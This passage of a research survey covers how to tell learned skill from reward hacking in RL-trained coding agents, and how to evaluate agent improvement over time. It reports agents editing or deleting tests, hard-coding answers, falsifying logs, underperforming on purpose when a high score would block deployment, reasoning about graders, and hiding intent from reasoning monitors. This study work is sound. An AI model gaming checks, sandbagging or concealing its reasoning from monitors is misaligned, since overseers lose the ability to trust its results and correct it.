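The tasks should be newer than the model's training data or come from a generator. Their wording should change as well as their numbers, because Qwen kept using code when a problem's numbers changed but stopped when its story changed.

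If a method works on Qwen but not on Llama, the gain on Qwen may still be real, because the Llama model may lack the behaviour that training would amplify. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote code on MATH-500 before training, so training with a random reward had no code-writing behaviour to strengthen.

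## How can learned cheating be told from learned skill?

Training can also raise a score by teaching an agent to cheat. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and rewards it when the tests pass. The agent can repair the code or edit the tests so they always pass. Editing the tests is reward hacking because it earns the reward without fixing the bug. The agreement trap in self-play is a related failure, in which a solver earns reward for repeating the same wrong answer.

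Let $R_{\text{proxy}}$ be 1 if the grader accepts an attempt, and $R_{\text{true}}$ be 1 if the agent really did the task. The success rate on a reward curve is then a sum of two parts:

$$P(R_{\text{proxy}}=1) = P(R_{\text{proxy}}=1,\ R_{\text{true}}=1) + P(R_{\text{proxy}}=1,\ R_{\text{true}}=0)$$

If apparent success rises from 40% to 70%, real success may have risen by 30 points, or it may have fallen by 20 points while false success rose by 50. False success isn't always cheating, since a grader can accept an honest mistake.

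### Ways to detect cheating

One approach is to give the agent tasks that it cannot solve honestly. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, takes programming problems and changes their tests to contradict the task. An agent can pass only by hacking the tests or writing a special case for them (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*), so any pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge the solution.

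This method can't show how often an agent cheats when an honest solution exists. It also misses agents that try to cheat and fail. According to *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), some passes may be harmless because the agent is correcting a plainly wrong test, although its instructions forbid this.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. Most of the problems can be solved without cheating. The agent can read and edit everything in its folder, which contains the problem, some of the tests and the script that runs them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and ran them afterwards. An agent that has copied the expected answers from the visible tests should fail the hidden ones.

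Three commercial coding agents (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro) produced a total of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were incomplete rules of thumb, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Hidden tests also failed to catch some bad solutions. Three Claude Code solutions that used incomplete rules of thumb passed every test because the tests for those problems covered too few cases.

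Another approach is to build an environment that records both whether the agent passes the test and whether it solves the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number game into a small programming task. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The agent can fill in a correct expression, change the target, or rewrite the test to accept anything. The test result gives $R_{\text{proxy}}$. A separate program checks the expression against the original numbers and target to give $R_{\text{true}}$, which is never used in training.

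The measurement is exact, but it requires a task whose true result takes little compute to find. Countdown-Code also covers only open cheating within a single turn, not cheating spread over a long attempt. It doesn't count it as cheating when an agent tampers with the test and also gives a correct answer. Gemini CLI did something like this in EvilGenie, where it edited the test script even though its solution passed the original.

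Finally, a person or another model can read the agent's work. GPT-5 as a judge missed two of 12 confirmed cases of cheating. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. On the problems with sound tests, it missed no known case and wrongly flagged one solution. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which the judge had not seen because it was given only the problem and the final code. People reviewed the solutions that an automatic method had flagged and only a sample of the rest, so cheating that every method missed could have gone uncounted.

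Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating, which can matter more than how they detect it. The table gives Gabor and colleagues' classification for the 145 problems with sound tests.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers or changed tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
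| Incomplete rule of thumb | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Claude Code cheated on 2% of problems if cheating includes only hard-coding and changing tests, and on 23% if it also includes using rules of thumb. Gemini CLI deleted the test script only after its solution had passed, probably because training had taught it to clean up. A detector that flags any change to the test files would count the deletion as cheating.

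How often agents cheat also depends on the task. On nine further problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them and Claude Code on three. In ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by giving a wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. Agents may be more willing to hard-code an answer when it is correct, though nine problems are too few to be sure.

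### Cheating that grows during training

Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO to train eight open models directly on Countdown-Code, with a reward for passing the test and a small reward for format. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, even though cheating would also have earned the reward.

The researchers then added a common first step, fine-tuning the models on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but these included some in which o4-mini had cheated, as it occasionally did when it couldn't find an answer. Those made up 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 of 15,599 examples. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but several began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat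 without the fine-tuning, ended up cheating in 96% of attempts. Some models abandoned correct methods they had been using.

The 1.2% of bad examples caused the cheating. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any condition they tried on this model.

A short calculation shows why rare cheating can become common. Suppose an agent tries to solve the puzzle in 99% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, and in the other 1% it rewrites the test, which always works. The average reward is 0.604 and the standard deviation is 0.489. The advantage of a cheating attempt is $(1 - 0.604)/0.489 = +0.81$. An honest success gets the same advantage, but honest attempts also fail, and their average advantage is $(0.6 - 0.604)/0.489 = -0.01$. Wen and colleagues found the same effect for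 correct reasoning. GRPO reinforces whichever method is more reliable, so it reinforces honest work only if cheating fails more often. If the agent never cheats, there is no cheating to reinforce, which would explain why a few demonstrations matter so much. Demonstrations don't always lead to cheating, though, since Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning and still almost never cheated.

The demonstrations also influenced how the agents cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

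### Does cheating carry over to other tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the trained models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each solution cheated, for instance by copying expected answers from the visible tests. Its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. The cheating rate is the share of flagged solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

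For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 0.04 in the base model to 0.41 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 0.03 to 0.38. These increases combine the effects of both stages, but the Qwen3-8B results separate them: the rate rose from 0.03 after fine-tuning to 0.17 after reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuned models rewrote the test on Countdown-Code but copied answers on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit the reward. However, they presented the HumanEval problems in the same layout as Countdown-Code, which may have prompted some of the cheating.

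The cheating rate is a share of passing solutions, so it can also rise without any more cheating if the model gets worse at solving problems honestly. This is unlikely to be the main cause here. Of every 100 passing solutions from the base coding model, 4 involved cheating. For the rate to reach 0.41 with the same 4, the number of honest solutions would have to fall from 96 to about 6. Reporting that number alongside the rate would show how much of the rise came from fewer honest solutions.

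A lower cheating rate can be misleading in the same way. In one Countdown-Code experiment, adding a strict instruction not to modify the tests reduced cheating to below 20%, but true success fell to zero. Penalising the agent for tampering also reduced cheating, and true success recovered and kept improving. On HumanEval, larger penalties lowered the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.38 to 0.15.

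Khursheed and colleagues found less transfer when they trained gpt-oss-20b on programming environments that it could exploit. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench, but only slightly on the half that uses larger software projects and on a set of mostly written tasks where the model already cheated often.

### Larger models before and after reinforcement learning

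These experiments used tasks that invited cheating. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether ordinary training has a similar effect. They compared four pairs of open models from before and after training that included reinforcement learning. They define "specification gaming" as an action that scores well but that the developer or user did not intend. They built eight settings, three in coding or data entry and five in other areas. In one, the agent has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the scoring program checks only each summary's format. The agent games the task if it invents a summary and doesn't report the missing article. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

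The later model gamed its tasks more often in every pair. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, and a 170% increase could mean a change from 5% to 13.5%. The increase was 56% between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. It was smallest, at 32%, between two versions of OLMo 3, where the earlier model had already trained on reasoning written by other models. The later OLMo model was also trained on human or model preferences, so its increase may not all come from reinforcement learning.

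On average, the cheating rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This is consistent with models learning to cheat on coding tasks during training and carrying the habit over to other tasks. But before training, the models had trouble with the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. Researchers could check this by asking the models from before and after training to exploit each task deliberately. If the earlier model usually failed, its low cheating rate would be weak evidence that it was less inclined to cheat.

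Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not examine the original training data, so they could not tell whether training rewarded cheating itself or only a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

### Are newer commercial models cheating less?

In EvilGenie, Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less with each release, both on problems with sound tests and on ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues, summarizing Anthropic's reports, describe a similar fall in the company's own tests, where an automatic classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts at tasks where models are prone to cheat and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Across developers, however, they found no significant trend.

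They also warn that cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the problems it can't solve and never on the others. If it can solve 40% of a benchmark, it cheats on 6% of the problems. A later model with the same habit that can solve 90% of the same benchmark cheats on only 1%, so the cheating rate falls by five sixths with no change in tendency. A fairer comparison would use problems that are equally hard for each model, or report each model's cheating rate only on problems that model can't solve.

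There is evidence against a general decline in cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, which tests AI models, recorded its highest detected cheating rate for any public model on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using one of its standard agent programs.

How models rank for cheating also depends on the benchmark, so one benchmark can't establish that a model is honest in general. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out in EvilGenie for cheating on problems with sound tests, but it was one of the two models with the lowest cheating rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings.

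### Reasoning about the grader

Agents sometimes reason about how someone will score or monitor them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this metagaming when the feedback or oversight is not part of the scenario the task describes. For example, an agent with an impossible programming task may wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits. This counts as metagaming even if the agent is wrong about the grader or hasn't decided whether it is in training, a test or real use.

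One study examined a part of the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment-test environments. On tests of engineering ability, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

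In one environment, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a question-answering test, the researchers told the model either that a high score would block its deployment or that a low score would. Its reasoning about the test increased over training only when a high score would block deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose.

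Metagaming is different from cheating. During this part of the training, successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all the training environments, but in the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely, bad behaviour stayed about as common or increased. The model's reasoning was also hard to interpret. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to outside oversight, and the researchers had to read extensively by hand to find them. A critical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

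### Does the agent follow the grader or the developer?

Written reasoning can't settle whether an agent is working for the grader's approval. Nor can ordinary behaviour, because an agent that wants approval and an agent that wants to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes the grader wants and see whether its behaviour follows. They call the tendency to follow the grader reward-seeking. The test works like this:

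1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority can be the users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. A second set of documents swaps the two preferences.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what is rewarded and never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them.
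4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The opposing authority is necessary because, in early trials without one, a model that learned only what one authority wanted assumed that the others wanted it too. A change in behaviour could therefore have been an attempt to please any of them.

If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other authority and $f$ a behaviour, such as using double quotes in code, the score is

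$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the behaviour occurs under each set of beliefs and $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive score means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps behaviours comparable when some are already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for each version. They then applied it to checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, again before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while comparisons between other authorities changed little or not at all. This control matters because if later checkpoints had merely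 been better at applying what they had read, every comparison should have changed.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
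| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grows from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the first column. The documents therefore changed its behaviour mainly by leading it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, and its honesty in that condition depended on that belief.

Reward hacking appears to strengthen this tendency. When Højmark and colleagues applied the test to a gpt-oss-120b model trained to cheat on tests, its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks, and they describe checkpoints from partway through development, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Small differences between the sets of documents could still favour one authority.

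### When does a model start to recognise tests?

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) investigated where models get a simpler ability, telling a test from ordinary use. They used OLMo 3, whose developers publish a checkpoint from each training stage: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO), and the final reasoning model, Think.

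A probe trained on the models' internal activations could separate real chat messages from benchmark questions to some extent even in the base models. The separation became clearer with supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the later stages, including reinforcement learning, so those stages did not create it. However, the probe may partly detect the style of benchmark questions rather than a belief about being tested.

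GPT-5.4 also rated how much each model's text showed awareness of being tested. The table gives the share of 3,000 responses at each stage.

| Stage | 7B, weak or ambiguous | 7B, explicit or strategic | 32B, weak or ambiguous | 32B, explicit or strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17% | 0.34% | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.57% | 0.17% | 3.30% | 0.07% |
| DPO | 2.27% | 0.23% | 3.70% | 0.13% |
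| Think | 3.03% | 0.20% | 5.97% | 0.13% |

Heidari and colleagues report that stated awareness increased with training, but all of the increase came from weak or ambiguous remarks. Clear statements of awareness were rare throughout and, if anything, became rarer. Because these rates are small and come from a single benchmark about honesty, they are a poor basis for comparison with o3.

Across six models, the probe's score for a prompt was also almost unrelated to how much awareness of being tested the response showed. The correlation stayed below 0.19, close to what a random direction in the activations would give. Pushing the activations towards the test side still made several models mention tests more often. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes, but a model may represent a prompt as a test without mentioning it.

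### When the visible signal falls

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning detects only the cheating that the agent mentions. If $T$ is the number of shortcuts an agent takes and $m$ the share that it mentions, the monitor sees

$$V = T \times m$$

$V$ can fall because the agent takes fewer shortcuts or because it mentions fewer of them.

Training an agent to satisfy the monitor can lower $m$. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent this way. Khursheed and colleagues report that the agent learned to hide its intent, and Khalifa and colleagues report that it still cheated at high rates.

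Suppose an agent takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. After training against the monitor, it takes 60 and mentions 30. The number of shortcuts the monitor detects falls by two thirds, from 90 to 30, but the agent takes only 40% fewer shortcuts, and the number it doesn't mention triples from 10 to 30.

Safety training can also make it unclear why visible metagaming fell. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts at the end of o3's early reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released model, and falsified logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model clearly behaved better in this test, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether it stopped reasoning about oversight or stopped writing that reasoning down. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7%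 to 10.8%. Further capabilities training after safety training may also bring the reasoning back. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes researchers who saw reasoning about reward increase under those conditions, though they hadn't studied it in depth.

Models can also represent the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training, and suppressing it lowered the model's reward.

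Khursheed and colleagues found that cheating can become harder to detect even when the model's reasoning is not penalised. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written principles, including never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for cheating on programming tasks. Models with this earlier training still learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than they did of the original model's.

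Agents do not always act on their written reasoning, so a transcript with no mention of cheating is weak evidence of honest work. Stronger evidence comes from checking whether the agent changed the test files, whether its answer is correct for the original problem, and whether its code passes tests it had no access to. If the agent mentions cheating less often but these checks show as much of it as before, only its written reasoning has changed.

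## How should improvement over time be tested?

Checks for cheating make scores more trustworthy, but comparing one score from before training with one from after is still a limited test of improvement. The difference depends on when training stopped. It doesn't show whether the agent lost other abilities during training, or whether the same computing used for extra attempts would have raised the score as much.

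Researchers can test improvement over time by scoring successive checkpoints on a fixed set of held-out tasks, plotting performance against a budget of time or attempts, and scoring each ability separately. Most of the 2026 benchmarks that do this keep the model's weights fixed and let the agent change only its notes, skills or code, so their designs are more useful for reinforcement learning than their results.

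### A fixed test for successive versions

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The underlying model stayed fixed while the agents rewrote their own prompts, tools and control code over 15 generations.

The set of 76 training problems got harder as the agents improved. Whenever the best agent solved more than 30% of them, the system replaced up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved. The replacements came from the next level of difficulty if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the current level.

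Scores on a changing benchmark aren't comparable, so Li and colleagues reran the best agent on each new version and rescaled. If its score was $r_t$ on the old version and $r_{t+1}$ on the new one, the difficulty coefficient $c$ became

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}$$

A drop from 0.40 to 0.32 therefore multiplies the coefficient by 1.25. This method probably overstates how hard the new problems are. The best agent ranks first partly because of luck on the current problems, so it would tend to score lower on new ones even if they were no harder. These errors multiply from one generation to the next.

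A fixed test of 244 other problems avoids this. These are the results for some of the agents:

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test problems solved | 12.7% | 38.9% | 11.9% | 40.6% | 45.1% |

Comparing only the first and last columns shows a gain of 32 points, but not that most of it was there by generation 2. A study that stopped at generation 9 would have reported no gain.

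In a second run, the 76 training problems never changed, and the best agent reached 32.0% on the test. Li and colleagues conclude that the hardening benchmark helped. But they tested nine agents from the hardening run and only two from the second, then compared the best of each. If all 11 had been equally good, random variation in test scores alone would put the best of nine about 3 points above the best of two. The actual gap is 13 points, but agents within a run also differ in real ability, which gives the larger group a further advantage. The hardening run also used more varied problems, and each condition had only one run. Replacing retired problems with new ones of the same difficulty would show whether difficulty or variety mattered.

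The same problem arises when researchers pick the best of many checkpoints by test score. They should choose a checkpoint using separate validation tasks, then run only that checkpoint on the test set.

### Four benchmarks of self-evolution

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, which scores several abilities at successive stages. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn unfamiliar business rules. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) follows an agent through one long attempt, and *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) keeps adding tools. In all four, the evolving agents' weights stayed fixed. Weights changed only in a side comparison, where Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models on another Qwen model's attempts. The gains were similar to those from giving the three models the other model's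 skill files.

| Benchmark | Held fixed | What the agent learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPathBench | Model and tools | Five trading episodes in a set order | Gains often shrink or reverse when conditions change |
| GDPevo | Model and business environment | Five training tasks, with answers, scores or neither | Gains of up to 16.4 points |
| EdgeBench | Model and task | Feedback during at least 12 hours of work | One long run beats several short ones |
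| EvoHarnessBench | Model and existing tasks | Practice tasks as tools, skills or helper agents are added | Gains in one environment but little in another |

### Separate scores for learning, retention and revision

In EvoPathBench, an agent trades in a simulated market based on real cryptocurrency data. It can update its memory or skill files after each of five learning episodes. The researchers copy these files before the first episode and after each one, then test each frozen copy on episodes from which the agent cannot learn.

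Three kinds of five-episode sequence test different abilities. In the first, all five episodes are of one type, which tests whether learning carries over to new episodes. In the second, two episodes of one type are followed by three of other types, which tests whether the agent keeps what it learned. In the third, a rule changes after three episodes, which tests whether the agent notices the change in the remaining two.

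Lin and colleagues make two comparisons at each stage. If $Y$ is the score on a held-out episode, they compute

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{evolving}} - Y_{\text{baseline}}], \qquad \text{effect of stored files} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{on}} - Y_{\text{off}}]$$

The baseline agent goes through the same sequence without storing anything. "Off" means that the evolving agent cannot read its files during the test. Since the weights never change, the evolving agent should perform about as well as the baseline when it is without its files.

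They agree for SkillBoost, the best of the methods tested, which gained 1.60 on similar episodes and 0.54 under changed conditions. Turning its skills off lowered performance by 1.24. Another method, SkillOpt, gained 0.76 on similar episodes and lost 0.27 under changed conditions, an average gain of about 0.25 if both count equally. But turning its skills off made almost no difference (−0.03). Differences of up to about 0.3, including SkillOpt's loss under changed conditions, may therefore be noise.

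The retention results show why a baseline is necessary. The baseline agent, which stored nothing, still scored lower on the retest in 23.6% of cases, so a lower score is not enough to show forgetting. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its average drop was larger, at 5.6 compared with 3.1 for the baseline. No method reliably revised the rule that had changed.

These tests carry over well to reinforcement learning because a saved checkpoint is already a frozen copy of the agent. Researchers could train an agent on Sokoban, then on WebShop, and retest it on Sokoban after each stage. They would compare the trained agent with the base model instead of with an agent whose files are turned off. Each stage would need many more than five episodes, though.

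EvoPathBench also found that having more checkpoints to choose from can lower an agent's score under changed conditions. With four candidate updates instead of one, the best candidate was better, but the agent's score under changed conditions fell by 1.46. Validation results agreed with held-out results only 56% to 57% of the time.

### Rules that the model cannot already know

GDPevo has 240 business tasks in 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five test tasks. The tasks depend on rules specific to one company, such as which sponsors get priority and which customers are blacklisted. An agent is unlikely to have seen these rules in pretraining. Each training task involves only some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways, so an agent can't succeed just by remembering a training task.

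Zhou and colleagues gave agents the training tasks with correct answers, with scores for their attempts, or with no feedback. The agents wrote what they learned into a skill file. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, from 50.6% to 67.1% when it had the answers. A model given all the rules scored 91.6%, so the agents had missed many rules or failed to apply them.

These results depend partly on how the benchmark's tasks were selected. The benchmark includes a group of tasks only if a calibration agent, built on GPT-5.5, improved by about 10 to 30 points after seeing the answers and still scored below 80%. GPT-5.5's average gain of 15 points in the main experiment is therefore unsurprising. Differences between models are more informative, such as the gap between GPT-5.5's gain and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of only 5 points.

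Skills that agents learned from scores improved results in three of six transfers to other business areas, compared with one of six for skills learned from answers. Zhou and colleagues liken learning from scores to reinforcement learning, but the agents were editing a text file, and each result rests on five test tasks. The experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning transfers better than fine-tuning.

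GDPevo's design allows weight updates. Five training tasks would be too few for a typical GRPO run, but the benchmark's generator could supply more tasks with the same rules.

### Learning curves under a fixed budget

EdgeBench has 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics. Agents work on each for at least 12 hours and can submit their work for scoring along the way. The benchmark also scores their work at regular intervals without showing them the result. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far closely follows the curve

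$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and $\beta$ the steepness. The close fit says little about how agents learn, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well (average errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39). A best-so-far score also can't fall, so it would hide forgetting or collapse. For a reinforcement learning run, researchers should plot the current checkpoint's score against the number of rollouts or the computing used.

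A long run also gives an agent more chances to get lucky. To control for this, ByteDance Seed compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. Across 17 tasks, the continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six averaged 36.1, so repeated luck doesn't explain the whole result. But some tasks may need more than two hours of work, even for an agent that learns nothing from feedback. A 12-hour run without feedback would test this.

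*EdgeBench* also compares how fast different models learn, using 18 tasks on which their first attempts scored about the same. From September 2025 to April 2026, the gain in the first two hours rose about eightfold. The similar first scores make it less likely that prior knowledge explains this increase, but they don't rule it out, since a newer model may know more about the later steps of a task.

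### When the tools change

An agent's score can fall even if neither its weights nor its memories change. EvoHarnessBench adds tools, skills or specialist agents in three to six stages and retests earlier tasks at each stage. Without any learning between stages, performance on earlier tasks dropped by 12% with added tools, 14% with added skills and 46% with added specialist agents, even though everything the agent needed for those tasks was still available.

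Letting agents learn from practice at each stage had mixed effects. On a set of office workflows, an agent solved 38.6% of tasks with a memory of past tool use and 30.2% without it. On the other set, which has only 63 tasks, it solved 10.1% with the memory and 12.2% without it, a difference of about one task.

Ke and colleagues did not train any weights, but a reinforcement learning study could use the same design. If developers add tools during training, they should test each checkpoint with both the original tools and the current set. Otherwise, a drop in performance caused by the longer list of tools could look like forgetting.

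### Retries, budgets and access to the grader

In his survey of multimodal agents, Jiang lists 13 benchmarks of self-evolution. Only two of them, SEAR and GameBoyWorlds, list weight updates among the changes their agents made. Only four compare the evolving agent with a non-evolving one on a matched budget.

*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) shows how much an agent can gain from retries alone. It has 128 phone tasks. According to *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), which uses the benchmark, an agent gets up to three attempts at a task and passes if any succeeds. Jiang reports that retries alone raised the score of the agent M3A by 14.9 points. Removing long-term memory from another agent, Agent-S2, lowered its score by 20.0 points under the same three-attempt limit.

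Retries help even an agent without memory, so measuring what memory adds requires comparing the agent with and without it. This comparison can also show that memory hurts performance. On simulated robot tasks in SEAR, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without stored skills and 42.4% with skills it had written itself.

The budget should include human help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists a robot-training method, RoboCoach, that used 150 additional human demonstrations over three rounds. Each task was tested only 20 times per round, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

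Access to the grader can matter as much as retries. In PhysRSI-eval, a set of simulated robot tasks, agents succeeded in 15 of 36 late-round attempts when they could use the grader and 5 of 36 when they couldn't. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The result doesn't show whether the agents exploited the grader or learned from its feedback as intended, because withholding the grader prevents both.

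Researchers can separate these explanations by letting agents learn from the grader and then slightly changing its criteria. Jiang cites a study of simulated robots that let agents see the simulator's criteria for success and then changed those criteria slightly. The agents' gains vanished, so they had fitted their behaviour to the exact criteria they had seen.

### When the test setup changes

A model's harness can change its score more than a new version of the model does. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in interactive environments whose rules they have to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

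ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the earlier model's scores as 99.9% and 62.7%. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large effect from these two features with GPT-5.6 Sol.

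GPT-6.2 Astra in the adapted setup scored 37 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard one. With both models in the standard setup, the gain was only about 8 points, and the adapted setup left almost no room for improvement. A training study should therefore test the base model and every checkpoint with the same harness, memory and limits on turns and tokens. It should also check that the base model's score leaves room to rise.

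### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a team trains a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to handle requests in a simulated office with email, a calendar and spreadsheets. Each training run has 300 steps of 128 rollouts. Before training, the team sets aside four groups of tasks:

- 200 validation tasks from the office, for choosing prompts and checkpoints.
- 400 newly generated office tasks with different names, files and wording.
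- 400 tasks from two other environments.
- 200 tasks that the base model already does fairly well, to test retention.

The team then does five training runs with different random seeds. As a control, it does five more with a random reward for completing a task but the same penalty for invalid commands. It also tests the base model five times with the best prompt it can find. In every training run, the team scores a checkpoint on the validation tasks every 50 steps, chooses one, and runs only that one on the test tasks. A separate program, which agents never see, checks whether the files and calendar are correct at the end.

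The margin of error depends on how much training runs differ from each other, as well as on the number of tasks. With $n$ runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2\right)}$$

Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and chance in one pass over 400 tasks contributes a separate standard deviation of 2.5 points. With five runs per condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 7 points. Doubling the number of test tasks only reduces it to 6.4, while doubling the runs reduces it to 4.4. With three runs per condition the margin is almost 11 points, and with one run per condition a team can't estimate it at all.

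To look for new abilities, the team also gives the base model 64 attempts at each of the 400 office tasks. Suppose it fails every attempt at 40 tasks that at least four of the five trained agents solve. The team then gives it 1,000 more attempts at each of those 40 tasks, and it solves 34 of them at least once. For each of the other six, 1,000 failures rule out a success rate above about 0.3%.

The table shows what the team could conclude from one set of made-up results. Scores are averages over five runs.

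| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
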